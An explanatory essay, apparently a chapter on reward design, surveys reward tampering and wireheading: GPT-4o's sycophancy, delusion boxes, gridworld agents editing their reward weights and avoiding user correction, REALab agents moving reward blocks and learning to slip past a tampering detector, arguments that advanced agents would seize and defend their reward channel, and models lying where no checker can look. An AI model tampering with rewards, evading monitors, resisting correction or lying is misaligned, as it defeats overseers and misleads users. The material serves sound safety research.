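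OpenAI ran into a similar problem with GPT-4o in April 2025, when an update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small live test seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it within days. The live test was a poor check on the new reward because it also measured whether users were pleased.

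*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ratings from ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or values, or in which they handed personal decisions over to the model. These ratings covered whole conversations, so they don't show that users preferred the risky replies to alternatives. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Using it to select replies did not change the share of risky ones much, so it was less biased towards them than the user ratings suggest but offered little protection against them.

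An obvious response is to wait longer before asking for feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues' data suggest that waiting would help in some cases. Users who had acted against their own values on the model's advice, such as by sending a message it had drafted, often regretted it and gave ratings well below average. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs from the model gave above-average ratings, and most of them still held those beliefs.

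## The chain of measurement between an event and the reward number

A reward can go wrong even when no person gives feedback, because several physical steps separate the event from the number the learning algorithm receives. Suppose a cleaning robot picks up some dirt. A camera photographs the floor, a program counts the clean tiles in the picture, and a computer stores the count in memory. The learning algorithm then reads the count and uses it to update the robot's policy.

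People might call almost any link in this chain "the reward". Strictly, the reward signal is the number in memory, while the intended reward is how clean the floor is. The distinction doesn't matter in practice while every step works, because a cleaner floor leads to a higher number. It starts to matter when an agent is capable enough to raise the value at one link without raising the others.

| What an ideal agent maximises | What it could do |
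|---|---|
| The cleanness of the floor | Clean the floor |
| The clean tiles in the picture | Tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens |
| The program's count | Rewrite the program to return the highest count for any picture |
| The number in memory | Overwrite the number |
| The size of the update | Keep raising the number |

In the first four rows, each agent has all the shortcuts of the agent above it, plus one more. The last row differs because many algorithms use a baseline. If the reward number stays at its maximum, the baseline rises to match it and the update shrinks to zero, so this agent needs a number that keeps rising forever.

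Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, trace a similar chain and give examples of failure at each link. In one hypothetical example, a surveillance system that earns reward for low crime short-circuits its cameras so that it detects no crime. In another, an automated system administrator detects that one variable in the computer's memory matches its reward perfectly and sets that variable far above its normal range. It could then encrypt the machine with a secret key so that nobody can lower the value.

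### Wireheading and the delusion box

Researchers use the term *wireheading* for an agent taking control of the measurement or delivery of its own reward. Most agents would have to reach some part of the physical chain to do this, unlike a model that grades its own work.

The name comes from experiments on rats that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They put electrodes in the rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves by pressing a button. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats quickly became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep. An animal normally has to sense food before the food produces a reward signal in its brain, and the electrode skipped that part of the chain.

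The rats didn't need to understand any of this, since after the first few presses, learning would have made them press more often. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau ask what a perfect planner would do with a similar opportunity. They imagine a *delusion box*, which lets an agent replace its observations with anything it chooses, and offer it to four ideal agents that differ in what they maximise.

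| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes | Sets the reward to 1 permanently |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as judged from its observations | Shows itself the observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of correct predictions | Shows itself a sequence it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids constant use |

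The prediction-seeking agent in effect uses the box to build its own dark room, where its observations are easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because the box shows only what the agent has programmed it to show, while the agent can still learn from the world outside.

The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to this, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. It will therefore use the box once

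$$p > p\,\bar r + (1-p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box by the time $p$ passes two thirds. If honest work earns 0.9, the threshold is 0.91. Raising the average reward for honest work delays the switch but doesn't prevent it while that average stays below 1, the box's fixed reward.

### Tampering with the reward function

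Everitt and colleagues study where such incentives come from by drawing *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Because such a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, the diagrams can rule one out but can't prove that one exists.

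They apply this to their grid of rocks and diamonds, where the designer wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. In this version, the grid itself contains the two weights that define the reward function:

$$R_t = w_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + w_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each weight flips between −1 and 1 when the agent steps on that weight's tile. The weights start out reversed, at 1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. A user stands on another tile, and if the agent passes over it, the user sets both weights correctly.

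The diagram has the path the designer intended, from the agent's action to the positions of the objects to the reward, and another from the action to the weights to the reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plays perfectly uses both. It makes both weights 1, most quickly by walking around the user and stepping once on the diamond tile, and then pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. Stepping on the tile changes the reward function directly, and avoiding the user blocks the feedback that would have corrected it. Everitt and colleagues count both actions as tampering with the reward function.

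### Judging plans by today's reward function

One remedy goes back to Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. The agent imagines how the future would go under each plan, and scores those imagined futures with the reward function it has now. At step $k$, the two kinds of agent maximise

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; w_t) \quad \text{(ordinary)} \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; w_k) \quad \text{(current reward function)}$$

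where $S_t$ is the state of the grid at step $t$ and $w_t$ stands for the weights at that step. The ordinary agent predicts its future scores, and the other agent scores its predicted futures. If the cleaning robot worked this way and its program could judge the floor itself, a plan to overwrite the stored number and leave the floor dirty would get a low score, because today's program would be judging a dirty floor.

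Future weights can still matter indirectly, because they determine what the agent will do later. An agent that accounts for this foresees that if the user corrects its weights, it will start collecting diamonds, which today's function scores at −1. It therefore avoids the user, leaves the weight tiles alone and collects rocks. If the agent instead plans as if it will always use today's weights, it has no reason to avoid the user, who stands on its direct route. The user corrects its weights, and it then collects diamonds. The table shows the outcomes with one rock and one diamond to collect.

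| Agent | Final weights (rock, diamond) | Brings to the goal area | Reward received | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, 1 | Both | 2 | 0 |
| Current function, foresees changes | 1, −1 | Rock | 1 | −1 |
| Current function, ignores changes | −1, 1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that protects its reward function does worse for the designer than the one that tampers with it, because the function it protects is wrong. If the weights had been right from the start, protecting them would have been useful. An agent that ignores future changes accepts a correction, but it also does nothing to stop an accident or a stranger from altering its weights. It can also waste work, for example by carrying rocks to the goal area and later removing them. Everitt and colleagues leave it to the designer to decide whether guarding the reward function matters more than being able to change it.

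The guarantee that the agent won't tamper also requires that the weights affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines could read the weights, the agent might change them to show that it is willing to cooperate. The method also needs an agent that predicts the future separately from scoring it. Many successful learners store only an estimate of future reward for each action, and Everitt and Hutter call adapting the method to such learners an open problem.

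### Tampering with the inputs

Scoring the future with today's program doesn't help if the agent can feed the program false input. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function share a camera that covers four tiles. The agent can stick a small picture of a diamond on the lens by visiting a certain tile. It gets the most reward by covering all four parts of its view with these pictures and then standing by the goal area, where the unaltered program counts four diamonds.

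Everitt and colleagues show that in principle a reward function can prevent this if it has access to everything the agent has done and seen. In their grid, it could reward the agent only for moving one step up, one step right and then stopping, which delivers the real diamond. But a designer who can list the right steps could program them directly. A useful reward function would have to recognise a finished task however the agent got there, and give no reward when stickers only make the task look finished. Another option is to score the agent's own model of the world instead of the picture.

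Having the agent and the reward function share a camera is a partial safeguard against tampering, because an agent that covers the lens also loses its own view. A designer who gives the reward function a separate camera, perhaps to make it more independent, removes this safeguard.

### A reward made of blocks

In most simulations the agent can't tamper with its reward signal, so experiments in them can't show whether it would. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated three-dimensional world without a protected reward channel. Two blocks lie on the floor, and the distance between them is the reward. The simulator sets this distance at every step, but the agent can push or carry the blocks. Depending on which block it moves, it corrupts either the next reading alone or all later readings.

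The agent's task is to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a door is worth 10, but taking it ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. An agent trained in the ordinary way ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks whose positions affected the reward reading. It carried them around because moving them changed the reading far more than any apple could.

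Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested a remedy with two parts. The first part replaces reward with *approval*, a score for each action that already accounts for its long-term consequences. The agent can then choose the action with the highest approval at each step, so it gains nothing by walking to the blocks to tamper later. But if collecting apples brings it next to a block, picking up the block still raises the next reading.

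The second part, *decoupling*, deals with this. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that answer. Suppose that collecting an apple deserves an approval of 1 and moving a block deserves 0, but that moving a block adds 10 to the next approval reading. An agent that asks about the action it has just taken reads 1 for the apple and 10 for the block, so it learns to move blocks. Now suppose it asks about a separately drawn action, and moves a block with probability $p$. The average reading is then $1 + 10p$ when it asks about the apple and $10p$ when it asks about the block, so the apple stays ahead by 1 however often the agent tampers.

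The general proof relies on the same fact that lets a baseline drop out of a policy-gradient update. If $\delta(k)$ is the true approval of the action $k$ that the agent asks about, and $c$ is the amount that tampering adds, the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k)]$$

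The last term factors into two averages because $c$ depends on the action taken, not on the action asked about. The average of $\nabla\log\pi(k)$ is always zero, so the tampering contributes nothing to the average update.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
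| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent with a protected reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The reference agent had no incentive to tamper, so its 6% probably reflects blocks it disturbed by accident. Decoupled approval matched that figure. (The approval agents in the table used policy gradients. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.)

The detector was a neural network that penalised the agent for apparent tampering and could end the episode. It caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode. Language models have similarly learned to persuade frozen graders.

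The experiment gave decoupled approval favourable conditions. The approval scores came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained on the true reward, so the scores were accurate about long-term consequences. A human supervisor's scores might not be. The proof also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent could ask about. An agent that persuaded its supervisor that moving blocks was a good idea would raise the score for that action alone, and decoupling would not cancel the increase.

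### The number as evidence

Another approach gives the agent a hidden quantity to maximise and lets it treat the reward number as evidence about that quantity. Suppose the cleaning robot's floor will be clean with probability 0.6 if the robot cleans it and 0.3 if it doesn't. A display normally shows 1 with probability 0.9 if the floor is clean and 0.2 if it is dirty, and 0 otherwise. Instead of cleaning, the robot can force the display to show 1.

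If the robot maximises the display, cleaning gives it an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 and forcing gives it 1, so it forces the display. If it maximises the probability that the floor is clean, it has to ask what a forced 1 would tell it. A forced display shows 1 whether or not the floor is clean, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{clean} \mid 1) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 1} = 0.3$$

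which is what the robot believed before it looked. Forcing the display has told it nothing and left the floor as it was, so cleaning is better.

But this works only if the robot allows for its own interference. If it interprets the forced 1 as it would a normal reading, it gets

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.66$$

which is higher than the 0.6 it can expect from cleaning. This robot also regards the number as evidence, yet it forces the display.

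Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a more general setting, where the agent doesn't know what its designers want and uses rewards as evidence. In their example, a chess program assigns probability 2/3 to a loss being worth −1 and probability 1/3 to a loss being worth 1. A neutral result is worth 0 under both hypotheses. The program can lose on purpose and rewire its sensor to report 1. Since a loss is worth 1 only under the less likely hypothesis, observing that reward would make the program certain that its designers wanted it to lose. It expects a value of 1 from this plan and 0 from a neutral result, so it loses and rewires the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent of this type always values an action at exactly the reward it expects to observe, so it behaves the same as an agent that simply maximises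 reward.

Their remedy limits which actions the agent may take. For each situation an action might lead to, the agent makes two predictions of the reward. One comes from its model of the world, including its sensors, and the other from its beliefs about what is wanted. For an honest loss, both predict −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. For a loss with a rewired sensor, the model of the world predicts 1 for certain, so the predictions disagree and the agent may not do it. With that option gone, losing is worth

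$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

and the agent prefers the neutral result. It can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can no longer choose an action because of what the reward will make it believe. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. (Riggable learning breaks a similar rule.) Nobody has to list the actions that count as tampering, because the agent detects them by comparing its own predictions.

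Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with a sensor that worked, reversed the sign of the reward, or was stuck at −3 or 3. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, the rule restricted their agent to states with a working sensor. The theory and the simulation cover only a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave longer sequences to later work.

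*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) applies the idea to people and animals. In standard reinforcement learning, reward both teaches the agent and defines its goal. De Font-Reaulx argues that nothing in us can easily do both. The signals that teach us, such as those from food or injury, are simple and innate. If these signals also defined our goals, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces them, yet people tend to regard such compulsive behaviour as a problem and can resist it. If reward is instead the achievement of acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, we need to explain how we acquired them, and learning a goal seems to require an earlier goal.

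De Font-Reaulx proposes separating the two roles. The signal is evidence about a hidden quantity called *basic value*, which the mind tries to maximise, much as the light reaching the eye is evidence about an object's distance. An optical illusion can mislead us, but we can discount it once we know how it works, and we should do the same with a reward signal that we have manufactured ourselves. Other information can also correct our estimate of basic value, as when someone who wants a donut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less.

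Basic value doesn't have to exist outside the mind. De Font-Reaulx's example is Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain his behaviour even if nothing is holy. This makes the theory easier to accept as psychology, but a designer who wants clean floors needs the hidden quantity to be an actual property of the floors.

### How the signal relates to the quantity

To learn about a hidden quantity, an agent needs to know how likely each signal is for each possible value of that quantity. For the robot, these probabilities were 0.9 and 0.2, and a forced display always showed 1. The robot can learn from experience how often the display shows 1 after it has cleaned, but not how often it shows 1 when the floor is actually clean, unless the robot has another way to check the floor.

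Everitt and colleagues raise this difficulty for agents that treat a user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible to learn what to collect, and it ignores sources it rates as unreliable. But the agent never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to specify how corrections depend on it. The designer might assume that users correct the agent more or less rationally, but this doesn't hold for corrections the agent has interfered with. If the specification is wrong, the agent may also treat a genuine correction as uninformative.

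One proposed safeguard combines this approach with the earlier one. The agent treats corrections as evidence to learn from, but plans as if nobody will change how it learns. It then has no reason to resist if the user decides the learning has gone wrong and replaces the learning process with a fixed reward function.

Everitt and Hutter ask for less. Their designer supplies initial probabilities for what might be wanted, which must agree with the agent's predictions of reward wherever the sensors are working. The designer can calculate these probabilities from a few situations known to be free of tampering. In their simulation, with ten possible goals and seven levels of reward, two well-chosen situations were enough, but they don't know how to do this reliably in general. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, also reports that traditional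 methods do poorly when the reward may be corrupt, even under strong simplifying assumptions and when the agent tries to compensate.

A sceptic could object that we are reading too much into the word "reward". On this view, a reward function is whatever function plays a particular role in a learning algorithm, and it neither defines success nor provides evidence of it. How it affects the trained agent depends on the rest of the algorithm, and we can find that out by studying the code and running it.

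The sceptic is right about the most common algorithms. De Font-Reaulx shows that a standard learning rule can estimate basic value without explicit reasoning about probabilities, if the signal is right on average. But an ordinary reward maximiser uses the same rule. If the robot learns this way, its estimate for cleaning approaches 0.62 and its estimate for forcing the display approaches 1, whether its designer calls the number a reward or an observation. De Font-Reaulx accepts that learning fails when the signal is systematically misleading, as when basic value is healthy eating and the signal is sugar.

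The distinction matters for an algorithm that stores a separate estimate of the hidden quantity and has a rule relating that estimate to the signal. The two robots that treated the display as evidence received the same number after forcing it, but they drew different conclusions because only one had a rule for forced displays. Even the sceptic can accept this difference, because it is in the code.

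### Whether advanced agents would interfere

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent could not learn from its rewards to distinguish the reward signal from the quantity it is meant to measure. People send a large reward to tell the agent that something about the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what that is. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because every reward that followed a clean floor, for example, was also a reward that someone sent.

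The agent can act on this without being certain of it. Suppose cleaning makes the floor 80% clean and produces a reward of 0.8, but the robot can also set the reward to 1 without penalty.

| Plan | Value if the floor matters | Value if the number matters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Clean and force the number | 0.8 | 1 |

Forcing the number is never worse than leaving it alone and may be better, so even a slight suspicion that the number matters gives a robot reason to force it. This changes if forcing the number has a downside. A robot that mostly believes the floor matters would lose useful information about the floor by spoiling the display, unless it kept a copy of the accurate reading.

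An agent might interfere with more than the reward number, because once it controls its own reward, it still has a reason to stop anyone from taking that control away. Writing for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Ring and Orseau give a simple example of this motive, in which the environment can overwrite the agent's code, but only with a program that always sets its reward to 0. A perfect reward-seeking agent with a delusion box then gets full reward for as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

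The argument holds only if the agent can think of the hypothesis that the number is what matters and doesn't start with a strong bias against it. The agent must also choose its actions by working out what its rewards are about, and be able to reach the machinery that delivers them. De Font-Reaulx says that a rational agent would not wirehead because doing so would create misleading evidence about its own target. That is true of an agent that already knows its target is not the signal. If Cohen and colleagues are right, the agent can't learn this from rewards, so the designer would have to build that knowledge in.

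Cohen and colleagues also discuss possible solutions, including agents that look only one step ahead and agents that imitate people, and describe their concerns about each. The block experiments give some support to both approaches. Agents that looked one step ahead tampered mainly when a block was within reach, and an agent that Kumar and colleagues trained to imitate a demonstrator ignored the blocks. However, these agents were much simpler than the ones in the argument.

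Critics mostly question whether a trained agent would try to get reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* considers agents trained with policy gradients, and uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. An agent can receive a lot of reward in training without having that preference. It may also understand that tampering would produce reward and still decline, as a monk might refuse a drug that promises more pleasure than meditation because taking it would change what the monk cares about.

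This reply is strongest for an agent that has never tampered. An agent that discovers tampering by chance during training can learn to repeat it without any view about what its designers meant. The ordinary agent in the block experiments probably began that way, by moving a block while exploring and receiving a larger number than it had received for any apple.

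## Rewards that depend on the learner's internal representations

A designer can compute the reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its sensor readings. A cleaning robot that tapes a photograph of a clean floor over its lens still knows that the floor is dirty, so it gains nothing from the photograph if the reward is based on that belief. To read the belief, the designer needs access to the robot's *internal representations*, the numbers inside it that stand for things in the world. But the robot learns these numbers, and further learning can change both them and the reward computed from them.

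### Utility over a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) took the idea from introspection. Hibbard's dogs were out of sight and quiet, so Hibbard believed they were resting in the kitchen and was content. The contentment came from that belief rather than from anything Hibbard could see at that moment. Someone who cares about their dogs in this way has reason to avoid any delusion that would hide how the dogs are doing. Watching a film is harmless because the viewer knows it is make-believe and doesn't revise any beliefs about the dogs.

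Hibbard's agent computes its reward, which Hibbard calls *utility*, in two steps. First it looks for the program $q$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that the program gives to the history, and $\rho(q)$ is higher for shorter programs. The winning program is the agent's model of the world. It has hidden states $z$, such as the whereabouts of the dogs, and the agent averages over what they might be:

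$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q^*)\,u(h, z)$$

In Hibbard's main example, the environment has three on-off variables that follow a fixed rule, except that one of them takes the wrong value 1% of the time. The agent sees two of them and earns 1 at each step if it correctly guesses the third, which always copies the previous value of one it can see. The agent also has Ring and Orseau's delusion box. While the box is off, the agent guesses right every time. If it switches the box on, it no longer sees the real values and has to work them out from memory, and the random errors build up. Its guesses would be right about 72% of the time after 70 steps and 51% after 350, so it leaves the box off.

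The agent has to know which observations it produced itself, so Hibbard makes utility depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. The robot that forced its display similarly needed a rule for the readings it had forced.

Hibbard argues from examples and does not prove that every agent of this kind would avoid the box. In a world without randomness, an agent that had learned an accurate model would neither gain nor lose by blinding itself. Everitt and Hutter state more generally that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the state of the world and not on what it has done to its sensors. An agent that is unsure which utility function is correct may still try to shift the evidence, as their chess program did by losing on purpose.

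### Lying and getting caught

Hibbard's utility depends on what the agent believes about the world. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way the brain does, argues that a reward should also depend on what the agent is thinking when it acts. His *Reward Function Design* calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on outwardly visible actions and the state of the world. Almost every reward function in the literature is behaviourist, but a curiosity reward is an exception because it depends on the agent's predictions.

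Byrnes objects that a penalty for lying looks the same to the learner as a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.6 on average, a convincing lie earns 1, and the developer subtracts 10 for every lie that a checker detects.

| Question | Chance of detecting a lie | Reward for honesty | Reward for lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker can look up the answer | 50% | 0.6 | −4 |
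| Checker can't look it up | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Training pushes the model towards honesty on the first kind of question and towards lying on the second. Raising the penalty to 1,000 changes only the first row. If the reward could depend on the model's beliefs, a penalty of 1 for asserting something it thinks is false would be enough, because an otherwise undetectable lie would then earn 0.

Byrnes concludes that behaviourist rewards will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave. He limits this claim to brain-like systems and to language models that get nearly all their competence from reinforcement learning. The claim also requires the model to distinguish questions whose answers can be checked from those whose answers can't. If the two kinds are equally common and the model can't tell them apart, lying earns −1.5 on average, and answering every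 question honestly earns more. But a more capable model is more likely to know when nobody can check.

A second reason to score thoughts is that some goals are hard to express as a ranking of outcomes. Byrnes imagines an agent that rates each plan by how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". No ranking of final states captures the second idea, because an agent could take control, give it back later, and reach the same final state as if it had never taken it. The agent has to judge the whole plan, including what happens along the way.

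### A reward that responds to a thought

Some of the rewards animals get seem to depend on their internal representations. Byrnes gives the example of a person who is afraid of spiders. Evolution could build a detector that responds to the sight of a large spider, but not one for the belief that a spider is under the sofa, because that belief consists of concepts the person learned. A spider under the sofa is still a danger, so the reward should respond to the belief as well as the sight.

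The similarity between the two situations isn't enough to keep the person avoiding a hidden spider. At first, they might avoid the sofa because it reminds them of the spider. But if the detector responds only to sight, thinking about a hidden spider never produces a penalty, so the person gradually learns that a hidden spider is fine. Closing their eyes would then also be a good way to avoid the penalty for a visible spider.

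Byrnes's solution puts a learned predictor between the thoughts and the reward. The predictor learns from the detector, and its output then counts as part of the reward. Suppose the predictor receives two numbers, one for "a spider is nearby" and one for "I can see it", and adds them up with weights that start at 0. When the spider is in view, both numbers are 1 and the detector reads 1. When the spider is under the sofa, the first number is 1, the second is 0, and the detector reads 0.

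| When the predictor learns | Weight on "nearby" | Weight on "I can see it" | Response to a hidden spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only when the detector responds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A predictor that always learns ends up copying the detector, so it adds nothing. If it learns only while a spider is in view, it raises both weights equally and never learns that the detector doesn't respond to hidden spiders. The belief alone then produces half the full penalty.

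Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain uses this arrangement to produce compassion. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and touch would train a predictor while other people are present, and the predictor would keep running but stop learning when nobody is there. Thinking about others' suffering would then be unpleasant in itself, which could explain why someone would refuse to destroy a planet of distant aliens in exchange for a cup of tea, even if nobody would ever find out. One reader doubts that the brain has such a readout for anything as complicated as other people's feelings.

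### When training changes the concept

A belief is useful as a basis for reward only if the reward doesn't shape it. Hibbard's agent chooses its model by how well it predicts observations and how short it is, not by utility. Most neural networks lack this separation because the same parameters produce both the internal representation and the actions, and reward can change all of them.

Suppose a robot represents the state of the floor as two numbers, and the reward is a fixed weighted sum of them:

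$$R = 2z_1 + z_2$$

Three of the ten tiles are clean, the robot's numbers are (0.1, 0.1), and the reward is correctly 0.3. Now suppose training adjusts the numbers in the direction that raises $R$ fastest, (2, 1), with a step size of 0.1.

| Training step | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Reward | Clean tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 of 10 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 of 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3 of 10 |

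After two steps, the reward is higher than 1.0, the value a spotless floor should receive. The robot hasn't changed its camera or the program that adds up the numbers, but those numbers no longer represent what they did when the designer chose the weights.

Whether this happens depends on how training uses the reward. If the reward $R_\theta$ depends on the learner's own parameters θ, the gradient of the expected reward has two terms:

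$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R_\theta(a)] = \mathbb{E}[R_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(a)]$$

The first term is the ordinary policy-gradient update. The second changes how the learner represents its action and the world while leaving both unchanged. The table covers only this second term. An engineer can drop the second term by treating the reward as a plain number, as policy-gradient training normally does.

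This removes the direct push but leaves indirect ones. Each update to the policy also changes the representation, because the two share parameters. A language model's internal state also depends on the text it has just written, so it can learn to write text that produces a state the readout scores highly.

There may be a deeper difficulty if goals determine which concepts an agent forms. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) point out that a hungry person sorts objects by whether they are edible, and a cold person sorts the same objects by whether they give heat. In their formal version, two patterns of experience belong to the same state exactly when the agent's goal ranks them equally. An agent would then have no need to distinguish a clean floor from one that only looks clean unless its goal already distinguished them, so a designer who hoped to use that distinction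 to define the goal would not find it in the agent's concepts. Amir and colleagues fitted their model to rats choosing between two wells of sugar water, and found that the rats' choices favoured larger and faster deliveries more than random choices would. This is evidence about what the rats wanted, but not about how their concepts formed.

### What a frozen copy repairs

The designer can freeze a copy of the robot's representation before training and compute the reward from that copy. Training changes the robot's representation but not the copy, so the reading stays at 0.3 until the floor gets cleaner or the copy receives a different picture.

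The second possibility is serious because the robot can still show the copy a photograph of a clean floor, or find an odd pattern of light that happens to raise the weighted sum. Language models have already learned to write wrong answers that a frozen copy of themselves rates as correct.

A frozen copy also no longer reads the beliefs of the agent in training. Suppose a language model learns that a bridge has closed and then tells a user that it is open. A copy from before the closure would represent the statement as true, so a lie detector attached to the copy wouldn't flag it. The copy evaluates the new model's words using the old model's beliefs, which makes it another outside judge. It can't distinguish a model that is honest from one that knows nobody can check, as Byrnes wanted.

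The designer could instead keep reading the current representation and recalibrate the readout as it changes. One reader of Byrnes suggests recomputing it continually from labelled examples. Say the robot's readout originally gave 0 for a labelled dirty floor and 1 for a labelled clean one. If a training step adds 0.5 to every reading, they become 0.5 and 1.5, and the floor with three clean tiles reads 0.8. Measured between the two examples, it is at

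$$\frac{0.8 - 0.5}{1.5 - 0.5} = 0.3$$

which is correct again. But this works only if training moves the labelled examples along with everything else. If it changes how the robot represents its own floor and leaves the examples alone, recalibration corrects nothing.

| What the designer fixes | How the reading can rise while the floor stays the same | Whose beliefs it reads |
|---|---|---|
| The weights in the sum | Training changes the numbers | The current robot's |
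| The weights and a copy of the representation | The robot changes what the copy sees | The old robot's |
| A set of labelled examples | Training changes the numbers for this floor only | The current robot's |

### Finding the concept again

Concepts also change for good reasons, as the agent learns more about the world. A frozen copy trained only on tiled floors gives no useful output for carpets. Updating the copy means finding the old concept in a new model, where it may have split in two or disappeared. Writers on AI alignment call this problem an *ontological crisis*.

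Suppose the robot's first model had a single variable for a clean tile, which the designer found by checking which variable matched a set of labelled photographs. Later the robot learns about bacteria, and its new model has two variables, "no visible dirt" and "few bacteria". Both match the old photographs, because the clean tiles in them had neither visible dirt nor many bacteria and the dirty ones had both. But the variables differ for a tile that looks clean after someone has wiped it with a filthy cloth. The old labels don't show which variable the designer meant, and the designer may never have considered the question.

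Hibbard recognised that a programmer can't write a utility function in terms of variables the agent hasn't learned yet, so the function has to begin with a *specification*, a description for the agent to match later to something in its model. For a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, the specification might include his name, his address and some photographs. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists and notes that the match may change as the agent learns more. If the specification matches nothing, the agent either fails or keeps looking. Even a careful designer can write such a specification. A chemist in 1750 might have asked a machine to remove the phlogiston from a room, but no variable in a modern model of chemistry corresponds to phlogiston.

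Whether a designer can write a model-based utility function therefore depends on how much they know about the environment. In chess, the programmer knows the whole environment and can write the utility function directly. Hibbard says a model-based utility function is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment. The physical world is somewhere in between, and Hibbard expects designers to know enough about people and objects to write specifications that work. That is plausible for John Smith, since any good model of a town would include its residents, but less plausible for honesty or health, where a better model may use different categories.

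A change of model also affects judgments about the past. In Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the agent infers its model from its entire history, so utility has to be a function of that whole history. When the robot learns about bacteria, it may conclude that last month's floors were never clean. A planning agent can recalculate its utilities, but an ordinary reinforcement learner has already changed its policy in response to last month's rewards.

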